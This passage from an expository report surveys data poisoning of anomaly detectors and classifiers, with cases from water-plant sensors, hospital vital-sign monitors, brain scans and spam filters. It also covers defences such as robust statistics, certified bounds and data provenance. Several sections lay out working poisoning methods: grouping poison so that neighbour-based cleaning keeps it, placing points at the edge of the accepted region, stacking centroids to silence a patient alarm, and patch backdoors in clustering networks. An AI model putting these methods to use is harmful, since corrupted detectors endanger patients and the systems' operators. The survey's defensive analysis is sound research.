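| Sequence autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 moments | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with 20 neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error at one moment | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest reading | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
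| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| PCA | Distance from the normal subspace | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histogram score | Rarity of each signal's value on its own | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to clusters, allowing for their size | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
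| Robust covariance | Mahalanobis distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

The local outlier factor, the angle-based detector and nearest neighbours were among the five best detectors on clean data but became the three worst after contamination. At their lowest, they scored no better than a program that flagged every reading, which would score 0.22. Each missed more than about 70% of attack readings in at least one test. Random insertion at the 1% level was enough to cut their scores to between 0.31 and 0.40, and the sequence autoencoder's to 0.44.

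These three detectors depend on a few nearby training points. If five inserted readings lie close to a new attack reading, the nearest-neighbour detector gives it a low score, even if thousands of normal readings lie elsewhere. The isolation forest averages the scores of 100 trees, each built from 256 readings. At the 1% level, a tree contains only two or three attack readings on average, which change its splits very little. The forest's stability has limited value, though, because it missed 42% of attack readings even with clean training data.

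The miss rates count individual readings, so a detector that flags an attack after five minutes has missed the first 300 readings, even if the warning came in time. An operator would also want to know how many attacks each detector missed entirely and how long it took to detect the others, but the study reports neither.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The way Ozbek and colleagues divided the data probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For every detector except the sequence autoencoder, they shuffled the readings before dividing them into training, validation and test sets, so a test reading may come only a second after a training reading. At the 1% level, they inserted about 2,800 attack readings, or one in 20 of all the attack readings in the data. The data contain 36 to 41 attacks, so this is roughly 70 readings from each. The detectors were therefore trained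 on dozens of readings from each attack as if they were normal, then tested on other readings from the same attacks.

That is a reasonable test for a plant whose archive contains an old attack that somebody later repeats. It is less informative about a new attack on a different sensor, because the new readings might lie far from any that were inserted. The random split may also have raised the clean scores, because each normal test reading has near-copies in the training data. A fairer test would insert some attacks into the archive and keep others only for testing.

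The clean validation data also helped the detectors. After each contamination, the researchers chose a new threshold using uncontaminated, labelled examples of normal operation and attacks, which could partly compensate for a change in the scores. A plant operator with such data could train a classifier on it or notice that the new detector had become worse. But most operators have few labelled attacks, and a mistake in the archive could affect their validation data too.

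The ranking also depends on how much the researchers tuned each detector. They recommend PCA and the one-class support vector machine as a good balance of accuracy, stability and speed, but these were the only two non-neural detectors they tuned. The other non-neural detectors used default or nearly default settings. For the neural networks, the researchers searched 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the sequence autoencoder. They chose the final versions partly for their performance under 10% similarity-targeted insertion, so both networks were partly tuned for one of the tests.

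The added noise had little effect, which is unsurprising because it was so small. Its standard deviation was 15% of each signal's own, which raises the variance of an altered reading by only about 2%. When a tenth of the readings are altered, the variance of the whole training set rises by about 0.2%. The study didn't test a sensor that is wrong in the same direction for weeks, which might do much more damage.

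The similarity-targeted method was often less harmful than random insertion, but this doesn't mean that deliberate poisoning does less damage than careless record-keeping. The method picks readings near the overall average, whereas an attacker who wants to hide a particular attack would pick readings near that attack. Unlike both of Kravchik's methods, none of the three adjusts the poison to the detector.

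This also explains how PCA could be stable here when ANTIDOTE showed that it was easy to poison on a backbone network. The attacker in ANTIDOTE increased the variance in the direction that would hide his flood. The inserted SWaT readings came from many attacks on different sensors, so the extra variance was spread over many directions. Suppose 10% of the training readings each have one signal displaced by one unit. If it is the same signal in every case, its variance rises by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the displacements are divided equally among ten signals, each signal's variance rises by only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, which is much less likely to turn the normal subspace towards any one attack.

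The autoencoder's result also depends on the data and the attack. On SWaT, contamination reduced its F1 score by up to 0.30 and PCA's by only 0.05, whereas in the earlier study of contaminated network traffic, PCA was affected more than the autoencoder. An operator choosing between them would have to test both on the plant's own data, using poisoned training data that targets the attacks that matter most there.

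## Medical detectors that learn the normal patient

The heart, lungs and blood vessels affect one another, so a patient's vital signs are linked much as the readings in an industrial plant are. Small changes in several signs may show that a patient is getting worse before any single sign becomes alarming. Lionel Tarassenko's group at the University of Oxford built a detector that looks for such combined changes, sold first as BioSign and later as Visensia.

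Nurses on a general ward measure vital signs about every four hours, and a patient can deteriorate badly in between. *Optimisation of a Multi-parameter monitor for Early Warning of Patient Deterioration* (Wong, 2008) cites a study of 326 patients in an American step-down unit, a ward for people who have just left intensive care. Vital signs worsened significantly in 59 of them, and the staff noticed only seven of these cases. Bedside monitors measure continuously, but they sound an alarm whenever one sign crosses a limit. Wong also cites 298 hours of intensive-care recordings in which 86% of the alarms were false and another 6% didn't matter clinically. Staff respond by widening the limits or switching the alarms off.

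### Turning vital signs into one score

The Oxford group trained the model on about 3,500 hours of recordings from 150 patients on an acute ward at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. Wong describes the procedure:

1. The program combines heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure into a vector every ten seconds. If a sign has no new measurement, the program repeats the last one.
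2. It discards implausible values, such as a heart rate above 300. It also discards oxygen saturations below 85%, which clinicians usually consider inaccurate.
3. It subtracts each sign's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all four count equally.
4. It sorts the vectors into 500 clusters and keeps only their centroids.
5. It places a bell curve on each centroid and averages the 500 curves. The result, p(x), estimates how common a combination of vital signs x is among the training patients.

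The model originally included temperature, but skin probes kept falling off. In a later American data set, 48% of the temperature readings were outside plausible limits, many of them drifting towards room temperature.

The alarm score is

log(1/p(x)) − log(1/p₀),

where p₀ is the density when all four signs are average. An average patient therefore scores 0, and the score rises as the combination becomes rarer. The alarm sounds at 3, which with natural logarithms means that the combination is about a twentieth as common as the average one. To avoid reacting to a loose sensor, the version tested in Oxford's emergency department waits until the score has been too high for four minutes out of five.

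The table shows how far one sign has to move to set off the alarm if the other three stay average. The last column gives the older rules that Wong quotes for calling a hospital's emergency team.

| Vital sign | Training average | Alarm below | Alarm above | Emergency-team rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, beats a minute | 84 | 26 | 142 | Below 40 or above 140 |
| Breaths a minute | 18 | 2 | 35 | Below 5 or above 36 |
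| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 83% | None | None |
| Blood pressure, mmHg | 95 (average of upper and lower) | 46 | 149 | Upper pressure below 90 |

The detector is most useful for combinations of readings. A heart rate of 126 and a breathing rate of 31 are each about two and a half standard deviations above average. Neither alone would trigger the team's rules or the detector. Together they lie roughly three and a half standard deviations from the centre, which should be enough for an alarm.

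The lower limits are less reassuring. A patient who took four breaths a minute and whose other signs were average would not set off the alarm, although under the emergency-team rules staff should call for help below five. In practice the patient's oxygen would soon fall as well. But the limits come from the spread of the training data, so breathing can become dangerously slow before it is unusual enough to set off the alarm.

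### Results in hospitals

Watkinson and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the John Radcliffe Hospital between 2003 and 2005, described in *Visensia for early detection of deteriorating vital signs in adults in hospital* (2015), a briefing from NICE, which advises the health service in England. High-risk patients had either continuous monitoring or ordinary ward care. A major event meant an urgent call for staff, a move to a higher level of care, a cardiac arrest or death. Within 96 hours, 113 monitored patients (56%) and 116 of the others (58%) had a major event, a difference that chance could easily explain.

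During the trial, BioSign only recorded data, and the researchers worked out afterwards when its alarms would have sounded, so nurses never received them. The trial is therefore evidence that continuous monitoring alone made little difference, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nurses had acted on the alarms.

Two senior clinicians judged that 652 of the 690 changes from normal to abnormal (about 94%) were real, meaning that the patient's vital signs were abnormal. But the alarms would have given doctors little help in deciding who was about to need urgent care. They would have sounded for 63% of the patients who had a major event and for 48% of those who didn't, so an alarm would have raised the probability of an event only from 56% to about 63%. The alarms would also have been frequent, at 2.93 per patient per day according to the review *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory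 Monitoring on General Hospital Wards*.

Hravnak, DeVita and colleagues (2011), in *Cardiorespiratory instability before and after implementing an integrated monitoring system*, tested alarms that nurses did act on. For eight weeks, the detector ran unseen in a 24-bed step-down unit in the United States. The staff then had 16 weeks to learn the system, and for a final eight weeks they followed a set procedure whenever it sounded. NICE gives these results:

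| | Before (326 patients) | After (306 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with any vital sign beyond its limits | 57 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Serious, persistent episodes per admission | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Admissions with at least one such episode | 20% | 15% |
| Deaths | 7 | 3 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. NICE reports no significance test for deaths. The alarms were also less of a burden than in the Oxford trial, at about one per patient per day.

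This is better evidence for the alarms than the randomised trial, but the study had no separate control group. NICE points out that staff received extra training between the two periods, which alone could have improved care. The first row also includes false readings, so nurses may have shortened some episodes just by reattaching a sensor. When the researchers counted only real abnormalities, the average time still fell from 28 minutes to 13.

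NICE also summarises a conference abstract by Choukalas and colleagues, who studied the 20 hours before cardiac arrest in intensive care. In 14 patients, the alarm came on average 15.1 hours before the arrest, while nurses first recorded a problem 9.3 hours before. This is weak evidence that the alarm detects deterioration earlier, because the abstract had no patients without an arrest. If alarms came at random at the Oxford trial's rate of 2.93 a day, the first one in a 20-hour period would come on average nearly 14 hours before the end. A later abstract compared 61 patients who had an arrest with 729 who didn't. The two groups began with similar scores and differed significantly only from ten hours before the arrest.

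### False alarms in an emergency department

In *A Large-Scale Clinical Validation of an Integrated Monitoring System*, Clifton, Wong and colleagues (2013) tested the same kind of model in the John Radcliffe's emergency department. The first phase covered 476 patients. Experts identified patients for whom doctors had stepped up care because of worsening vital signs, and 29 of them had usable data. Another 217 patients remained stable. The rest belonged to neither group, for example because doctors had stepped up their care for other reasons.

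The researchers also tried to correct two weaknesses in the original model. It gives all 500 centroids equal weight, so a cluster of 50 readings counts as much as one of 5,000, which makes rare states look more common than they are. Its training data also included some abnormal patients. The revised versions weight each centroid by the number of readings in its cluster and discard 100 of the 500, either those with the fewest readings or those furthest from the centre of the data. The table compares these models with a one-class support vector machine and with the paper scoring charts that nurses use.

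| Method | Stable patients with at least one alarm (of 217) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34 (16%) |
| Weighted, smallest clusters discarded | 36 (17%) |
| Weighted, furthest clusters discarded | 46 (21%) |
| One-class support vector machine | 58 (27%) |
| Old chart, every two hours | 49 (23%) |
| Old chart, every 30 minutes | 86 (40%) |
| New chart, every two hours | 29 (13%) |
| New chart, every 30 minutes | 54 (25%) |

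Clifton and colleagues conclude that the support vector machine was best at identifying deterioration. But the four automatic methods rank in the same order for detections as for false alarms, so the support vector machine may have had a more sensitive threshold rather than a better model of normal patients. Comparing detections at the same false alarm rate would have settled this.

Even if the original model had caught all 29 deteriorating patients, its 34 false alarms would mean that fewer than half of the patients it flagged in these two groups were deteriorating. The bedside monitors were still far worse, with 86% false alarms, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because one is a share of patients and the other a share of alarms.

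### Patients who are unusual but well

The model rates an oxygen saturation of 95% as more normal than 100% because the training data averaged 95%. Wong notes that this makes no clinical sense but changes the score only slightly. Larger errors can occur when a patient's healthy state differs from that of the training patients.

A patient with chronic lung disease, for example, may live with an oxygen saturation of 88%, about two standard deviations below the training average, so smaller changes in other vital signs can set off an alarm. If the model were a single round bell curve, a heart rate of about 130 would be enough, instead of 142. NICE warns that the score may also be less reliable in pregnancy, which changes several vital signs.

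Such patients are hard to represent in a small training set. If a condition affects 1% of patients, only one or two of the 150 would be expected to have it, and there might be none. If these patients supplied 1% of the readings, they might account for about five of the 500 centroids. Discarding the 100 furthest centroids to remove ill patients could then remove all five. But keeping them could make the detector miss a seriously ill patient with the same vital signs.

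A hospital might not notice the problem from its overall false alarm rate. If a group made up 1% of patients, and the detector wrongly flagged 60% of that group and 15% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 15.45%. The hospital would have to measure each group's rate separately, which requires enough patients in each group.

Wong proposed adapting the model to each patient using readings taken soon after admission. He describes an earlier study in which setting personal alarm limits typically took eight hours of data. Adapting the model would help the patient with lung disease, but if someone arrived already ill, the model would learn to treat that illness as normal. If the model kept learning during the stay, a slow decline could also shift it without raising an alarm, just as slow wear could shift NASA's model of a machine.

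### Detectors trained on healthy scans

Imaging detectors use the same idea to find lesions. A common type is an autoencoder trained only on scans of healthy people. When it reconstructs a brain scan with a tumour, it should replace the tumour with something closer to healthy tissue. The program then marks the places where the scan and the reconstruction differ too much.

A network that reproduces too much detail will copy the tumour and leave no difference to mark, while one that reproduces too little will blur the folds of a healthy brain and mark those instead. Even an accurate mark shows only that the tissue is unusual, so the program may highlight a harmless old scar. It may also mark the normal changes of old age if the healthy scans came mostly from young volunteers.

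Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, compared several detectors trained on healthy scans with a much simpler method that marks the brightest parts of the scan. They used a type of MRI in which many tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions look bright, and the simple method outlined the lesions better. A good score on such images is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what a healthy brain looks like. Learning from healthy scans may still help with lesions that are dark or that only distort the surrounding tissue, which the simple method would miss, so tests need to include a wider range of lesions.

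### Who could corrupt the training data

Visensia receives readings from bedside monitors and electronic records, and staff can type them in. Anyone who falsified these readings could hide one patient's decline or cause a false alarm. But that would not poison the model Wong describes, which, like NASA's detector, learned from an archive and not from live readings. To poison it, an attacker would have needed to falsify the original recordings or gain write access to the archive.

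An attacker with that access could exploit the equal weighting of the centroids. The alarm sounds only where the density is below about a twentieth of that for an average patient. If 25 of the 500 centroids (5%) lay at almost the same point, the density there would be high enough to prevent an alarm, however ill the patient was. Because equal weighting ignores cluster size, the attacker might need far fewer than 5% of the readings, although the clustering would tend to spread his centroids out. If centroids were weighted by cluster size, he would need about 5% of the readings, or 175 hours of false recordings. Discarding the furthest centroids would probably remove his too, but with the disadvantage for rare patients already described.

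Equipment can corrupt the data without an attacker. Clifton and colleagues found a lasting shift in 25 months of ear-thermometer readings from the Oxford hospitals, which began after somebody switched the devices' settings. Such a shift can make healthy patients look ill or ill patients look healthy. They located it with a program that tests each possible date of change, calculating how well the readings fit one average before that date and another after it. The same check could reveal sudden poisoning, but it would be less suited to a gradual attack, which has no single date of change.

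Most experiments on deliberate poisoning in medicine have targeted classifiers. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), Mozaffari-Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues added invented records to five medical data sets and trained six kinds of learning algorithm on them. The attacks could make a classifier favour a chosen diagnosis or simply make more mistakes. They still worked, though less well, when the attacker knew only summary statistics of the training data. As a defence, the researchers proposed tracking a model's accuracy and investigating unexpected changes. Tracking accuracy requires trustworthy labelled cases, which the developers of an anomaly detector may not have.

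Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argue that money gives people a motive to attack medical models. Doctors and hospitals already have reasons to describe treatment in ways that bring higher payments. If an insurer used a model to approve claims, they could also gain by adjusting a scan or a billing code until the model accepted it. The paper is mainly about evading classifiers, not poisoning them. But if the insurer later trained a new model on the accepted claims as honest ones, the manipulated claims would corrupt it, just as missed fraud can corrupt a bank's model.

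This motive is much stronger for billing than for patient monitoring. Corrupting a bedside monitor's model would endanger patients but bring the attacker no obvious payment, although a malicious insider or an extortionist might still try. The two papers show that such attacks are technically possible and that some people could profit from manipulating medical models, but neither documents a real case of poisoning in a hospital or shows how often anyone has tried it.

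The supplier has the most direct influence over detectors trained on shared collections of healthy scans. A hospital that downloads such a collection relies on someone else's judgement that the people in it were healthy. The supplier might overlook a tumour, and a dishonest supplier or an intruder could insert one deliberately.

### When treatment changes the records

Successful alarms can also bias the data used to train the next model. Suppose 1,000 patients have fast heart and breathing rates, and 300 would have a cardiac arrest without treatment. A monitor raises the alarm, doctors treat the patients, and only 100 have an arrest. A classifier trained on the new records without information about the treatment would learn that these vital signs carry a 10% risk of arrest instead of 30%. The hospital might then stop giving such patients early treatment because the model no longer flagged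 them.

An anomaly detector can make a similar mistake if its developers define normal patients as those who had no major event. The 200 patients saved by treatment would count as normal, and their dangerous readings would enter the training data. The effect would be the same as if somebody had deliberately added the records of 200 ill patients to the archive, even though nobody falsified anything.

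The problem also affects testing. Wong tested the model on recordings from the last phase of the American study, when nurses were responding to its alarms. If a nurse prevented a crisis, the record would show an alarm with no crisis after it, which could look like a false alarm. Researchers can reduce this error by recording when each alarm sounded and what treatment followed, then leaving those hours out of the normal data, but they still can't observe what would have happened without treatment. The first phase of the study avoided the problem because the detector ran without anybody seeing its scores.

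### Rules on updating medical models

Medical regulation makes uncontrolled retraining less likely. Visensia has a European CE mark, and NICE says that users can't change its alarm threshold of 3, so a hospital can't raise it when staff tire of the alarms. The American step-down unit used 3.2, but the researchers had chosen that value for the study after analysing the unit's data.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under final guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in December 2024, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application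 each time. A plan can also cover automatic updates, so the rules don't ban continued learning.

Such a plan makes gradual poisoning harder if the manufacturer tests every update against a fixed set of trustworthy cases. For a patient monitor, these should include recordings made before anyone acted on its alarms, because later ones would have the same treatment problem. The test also has to include the kind of patient that the poison or the feedback affects. A model that had learned to ignore one rare and dangerous combination of vital signs could still pass a test that measured only average accuracy.

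Keeping the model fixed avoids poisoning through updates, but the model keeps any errors from its original training data and can't adapt when the hospital changes. After the thermometer settings changed in Oxford, a fixed model that used those temperatures would have kept comparing the shifted readings with the old average until somebody noticed.

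## General defences and how realistic the attacks are

A manufacturer can leave a patient monitor's model unchanged for years, but a bank or mail provider has to keep training on new data, some of which may come from attackers. The obvious precaution is sanitisation, which means removing suspect points from the training data before fitting the model. NASA's engineers did this with Orca, and the RONI test did it for e-mail. The Milan researchers tried it on bank transfers but found no consistent benefit.

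### Why cleaning the data is circular

The defender needs a model of normal data to recognise an abnormal training point, but training was supposed to produce that model. If the defender computes the cleaning rule from the uncleaned data, the attacker can influence the rule as well.

Suppose a sensor's genuine readings are all 10, an attacker's false readings are all 1,000, and the defender removes anything more than three standard deviations from the average. If 5 in 100 readings are false, they lie 4.4 standard deviations from the average, so the defender removes them. If 20 in 100 are false, they raise the average and the standard deviation so much that they lie only 2 standard deviations away, and the defender keeps them all. The same would happen if each false reading were 1,000,000.

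A defender with separate trusted data can avoid this problem by computing the rule from that data. Otherwise, the defender needs statistics that a minority of the data can't move far.

### The breakdown point

The median is such a statistic. With nine readings of 10 and one of 1,000, the mean is 109 and the median is 10. Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must replace to move an estimate as far as they like. The attacker needs to replace only one reading to do this to the mean, however many readings there are, but about half of them to do it to the median.

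As with ANTIDOTE's medians, a smaller share of the data can still shift the estimate. Suppose honest readings follow a bell curve and the attacker places all his readings above them. If he controls 10% of the data, he moves the median by 0.14 standard deviations. If he controls 40%, he moves it by almost one. Such a shift may be enough to get a harmful case accepted if it lies just outside the accepted region.

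The median also treats each measurement separately, so it can't show how measurements vary together. In the first section's example, patients' heights and weights had a correlation of 0.8. If one record in ten is false and describes somebody three standard deviations above average in height and three below in weight, the correlation falls to about −0.05. The tall, light patient's Mahalanobis distance drops from 3.16 to 0.74, while the tall, heavy patient's is 1.16, so the more unusual patient now appears more normal. The false records score only 2.8, although the original model would have given them 9.5.

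The minimum covariance determinant, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in the 1980s, extends the idea of the median to many measurements. It looks for the most compact large group of records and ignores the rest. The determinant is a single number computed from the covariance matrix, and it grows with the volume the data occupy. For the honest patients it is 0.36, and with the false records included it is 2.92. The usual program searches for the smallest value as follows:

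1. The defender decides what share of the records to keep, for example 75%.
2. The program computes a centre and a covariance matrix from a few records chosen at random.
3. It measures every record's Mahalanobis distance from that centre and keeps the closest 75%.
4. It recomputes the centre and matrix from those records, and repeats the third step until the group stops changing.
5. It does this from many random starts and chooses the group with the smallest determinant.

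A defender who keeps 75% of the records can withstand contamination of up to about 25%, and one who keeps half can withstand nearly 50%. But like the stricter cleaning of NASA's archive, this method can discard legitimate but less common records, such as nightly backups that make up a fifth of an office network's traffic. It also needs many more records than measurements per record, because a covariance matrix for 1,000 measurements contains about 500,000 different numbers to estimate. Contamination can still make a detector less accurate, as it did for the robust covariance detector in Ozbek and colleagues' water-plant comparison, which works on a similar principle.

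### Poison inside the accepted region

Robust statistics and sanitisation both work best against extreme points, so a careful attacker avoids extremes. He can instead put his points on the edge of the accepted region, as in the attack on the web detector. If these points make up 10% of the training data, they move the average by a tenth of the region's radius.

An attacker can move the average further when each case has many measurements. With a single measurement, a rule might remove anything more than two standard deviations from the centre, so an attacker with 5% of the data could move the average by 0.1 standard deviations. With 100 independent measurements, a typical honest point lies about 10 standard deviations from the centre because its small deviations add up, so the rule has to allow at least that distance. The honest deviations point in different directions and cancel out in the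 average, but the attacker can make all of his point the same way, so the same 5% moves the average by 0.5. Checking each measurement separately wouldn't expose him, since he can reach a distance of 10 by shifting all 100 measurements by one standard deviation each.

### Certified bounds on the damage

A defender can test a cleaning rule against known attacks, but somebody may later invent a better attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated the most damage any attack could do. Their results concern classifiers that separate two labelled classes with a straight boundary, so they don't apply directly to anomaly detectors.

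In their setting, the attacker adds εn points to n clean ones. The defender removes every point outside a permitted set F and trains a classifier θ by minimising its loss ℓ, which is zero for a comfortably correct answer and at least 1 for a wrong one. The average loss on clean data after training is then at most about

min over θ of [average clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in F)].

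The trained classifier is the one with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned points together. Suppose some classifier has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and at most 0.2 on any point that the cleaning rule would accept. If the attacker adds poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, that classifier's total loss is at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08 per clean point. The trained classifier's total is no higher, so its average loss on the clean data is also at most 0.08. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the trained classifier gets at most 8% of the clean cases wrong.

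To find the bound, the program repeatedly picks the worst permitted point for the current classifier and adjusts the classifier to it. These points form an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the defender knows that the bound is close to the worst damage a permitted attack can do.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested rules that remove points too far from the centroid of their class. They first gave the defender the true centroids, then made him compute them from the poisoned data:

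| Task | Error without poison | Poison added | Error with true centroids | Error with centroids from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1% | 30% | At most 4% in the attacks tried; certified limit 7% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 30% | At most 4% in the attacks tried; certified limit 10% | 22% |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 12% | 3% | 23% | Not tested |

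The last two columns measure how much circular cleaning weakens the defence. In the digit experiment, the attacker placed nearly all of his points in one spot. They dragged the centroid towards them and rotated the permitted region, which then accepted points far outside the original one. With 5% poison or less, the bound still showed that the two image tasks were safe. The film reviews were vulnerable even when the defender knew the true centroids, because most of their 89,527 different words are irrelevant to the verdict, and the attacker could use those words freely.

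These limits are certified only if the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data and the cleaning rule discards few important honest points. The calculation also needs the clean data, which the defender of a live system doesn't have separately. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the calculation for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

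### Attacks designed to survive cleaning

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, attacked classifiers protected by five cleaning rules. Two rules measured a point's distance from the class centroids. The other three used, respectively, its distance to the fifth-closest training point, its distance from a subspace (as in the backbone detector) and a preliminary classifier's error on it. Each rule removed the most suspicious 5% of points in each class.

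Every earlier attack tested failed against these defences. The paper's own attacks added only 3% poison (about 124 messages for the spam classifier), and raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. An attack counted as successful only if it did serious damage against all five rules.

Against rules that depend on a few nearby points, the researchers put the poison in tight groups. Half a dozen nearly identical messages are one another's closest neighbours, so the neighbour rule keeps them however odd they are. Tight groups also shift the subspace towards themselves and make the preliminary classifier more likely to fit them. The researchers proved that, for the classifiers they studied and a fixed permitted region, an attacker can do as much damage with just two distinct points, one for each class, as with more. The attacker can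 add a little noise to each copy in case the defender deletes exact duplicates. A 3% minority hardly moves the centroids, so against centroid rules the researchers searched directly for the most damaging points that the rules would accept.

The attacker in this study knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's method. He also chooses the labels, which the dictionary attacker on SpamBayes couldn't do. A poisoned message might be a list of words that no person would write, so a human reader could spot it. The error rates are therefore a worst case, and they don't show precisely how anomaly detectors would perform. But grouping the poison applies to them too, because it exploits the neighbour-based cleaning rather than the classifier trained afterwards. A month of readings from a faulty sensor gets past Orca for the same reason.

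Another approach keeps suspect points in the training data but limits how far any one of them can change the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, call it promising and note that it came from privacy research, which aims to stop models from revealing individual records. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier simple, is a more basic way to limit each point's influence, but Koh and colleagues found that strengthening it can increase the damage because the classifier becomes less able to accommodate the poisoned points. Cinà and colleagues also warn that few researchers have tested defences against attackers who know about them.

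### Training on contaminated data

Recent work on anomaly detectors mostly concerns data that are already contaminated, with no assumption about who did it. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, propose a cleaning program called Bopeto, after the Lingala word for hygiene. It watches how an autoencoder behaves in the first ten rounds of training, before it has settled:

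1. After each round, the program measures the cosine similarity between each training point and its reconstruction. This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
2. It records how much the similarity changed since the previous round.
3. It computes the standard deviation of those changes, which is the point's score.
4. An isolation forest picks out the unusual scores, and the program deletes those points.
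5. The operator trains any detector he likes on the rest.

For example, if a point's similarity changes by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.05 in three rounds, its score is about 0.005. Changes of 0.30, −0.20 and 0.25 give a score of about 0.22. The method relies on anomalies usually being reconstructed erratically early in training, even if the autoencoder later learns to reproduce them.

The operator doesn't have to specify what share of the data is contaminated, which he would rarely know. But the isolation forest still needs a cutoff between normal and unusual scores, so the program in effect estimates the share itself. Masakuna and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the number of honest points the program deletes varies from run to run.

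The tests covered eight detectors and ten data sets, including network traffic, card payments and heart traces. On average, cleaning raised the F1 score by 11.2% and accuracy by 7.3%, but the gains varied by detector and data set. The local outlier factor's F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.76 on one intrusion data set, while the ordinary autoencoder's score stayed the same on five of the ten. Cleaning kept at least 90% of the uncontaminated points, but it deleted some even when there was no contamination, and it worked less well once contamination exceeded about 23%.

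The published figures should be read with some caution. Two tables in the paper give different gains for the local outlier factor on the same network data (0.12 and 0.58), and some of the listed p-values are above 1, which is impossible. The researchers also used part of the test data to set each detector's threshold, an advantage many operators wouldn't have.

Masakuna and colleagues mention poisoning as a motive for their work, but their experiments didn't include a deliberate attacker. They contaminated the data with ordinary anomalies from the same benchmarks. An attacker who knew the method could train their own autoencoder and choose points whose reconstructions change as smoothly as those of clean data. It is an open question whether such points would still do much harm.

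Hidden triggers are harder still to find, because the poisoned model works normally until the attacker uses the trigger. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, tested them on networks that sort unlabelled photographs into groups. Such a network is trained on two altered copies of each photograph, made for example by cropping and recolouring it, and learns to treat the copies as alike. A small patch that survives in both copies is easy to match, so the network learns to treat it as part of what the picture shows.

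The researchers added patches to 10% of the training photographs in a ten-category collection. The network then grouped 76.5% of clean photographs correctly, slightly more than a network trained without poison. When they put a patch belonging to another category on each photograph, the figure fell to 10.4%, about the same as guessing. The same patches barely affected the unpoisoned network.

On a second collection, the researchers repaired the poisoned network using another network trained on clean photographs. This raised accuracy on the patched photographs from 73.3% to 85.8%, compared with 89.0% for a network that had never been poisoned. A defender who already had a good clean network could use that one instead. The study doesn't cover anomaly detection, but a detector that measures distance to clusters of this kind could have the same weakness, and a test on clean data wouldn't reveal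 it.

### Controls on who supplies the data

Because no cleaning method is reliable on its own, Cinà and colleagues recommend combining data cleaning with ordinary security practices, such as restricting who can change training data, monitoring the system, and keeping records of who did what. Most of these controls take more work when honest behaviour changes.

A trusted reference set is a collection of cases that people have checked. The operator can compute a cleaning rule from it, or test every new model on it before use. If a model handles all 300 cases in a set correctly, its true error rate on similar cases could still be about 1%, and the test doesn't measure errors on cases unlike those in the set. The set also goes out of date; for example, after a website is redesigned, a good new model may fail a test on old requests while a bad old model passes. People then have to collect and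 check new cases at a time when the operator needs to retrain quickly.

Data provenance means recording where each training point came from and when. Once investigators identify a hostile account, they can use these records to remove everything it contributed and retrain the detector, though the records don't keep poisoned data out in the first place. They also take up storage and may contain personal information. If the operator trusts only sources with a long history, the detector will learn slowly about new customers, whose behaviour is often the change it needs to learn. This restriction also doesn't stop an attacker who uses a stolen account with a long history.

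Limiting each source's share of the training data forces an attacker to use more sources, as with false reports to Gmail. Suppose a training window holds 10,000 requests and no network address may supply more than 100. An attacker who needs 16% of the window must then use at least 16 addresses instead of one. But the limit also keeps only 100 of the 3,000 requests that an honest company sends through a single address. If the company's staff adopt a new program, the detector will learn little from their requests and may flag them.

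Delaying updates gives people time to notice an attack but leaves the detector out of date, as the 24-hour cache for web requests does. The operator can also keep old models and restore one after an attack. This is called rollback, and it discards what the detector has since learned from legitimate data. If poisoning began three weeks ago and the last safe model is four weeks old, rollback loses four weeks of learning. Good provenance records reduce the loss because the operator can remove the attacker's data from those weeks and retrain on the rest.

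The operator can compare new models with a much older one to catch gradual poisoning, as the developers of NASA's detector suggested. But neither that comparison nor the false-alarm guard for web requests can distinguish an attack from legitimate change.

### How common poisoning is

Researchers have studied poisoning far more often than they have documented it in real systems. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on attacks and defences published over 15 years. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mainly surveys and a few incidents.

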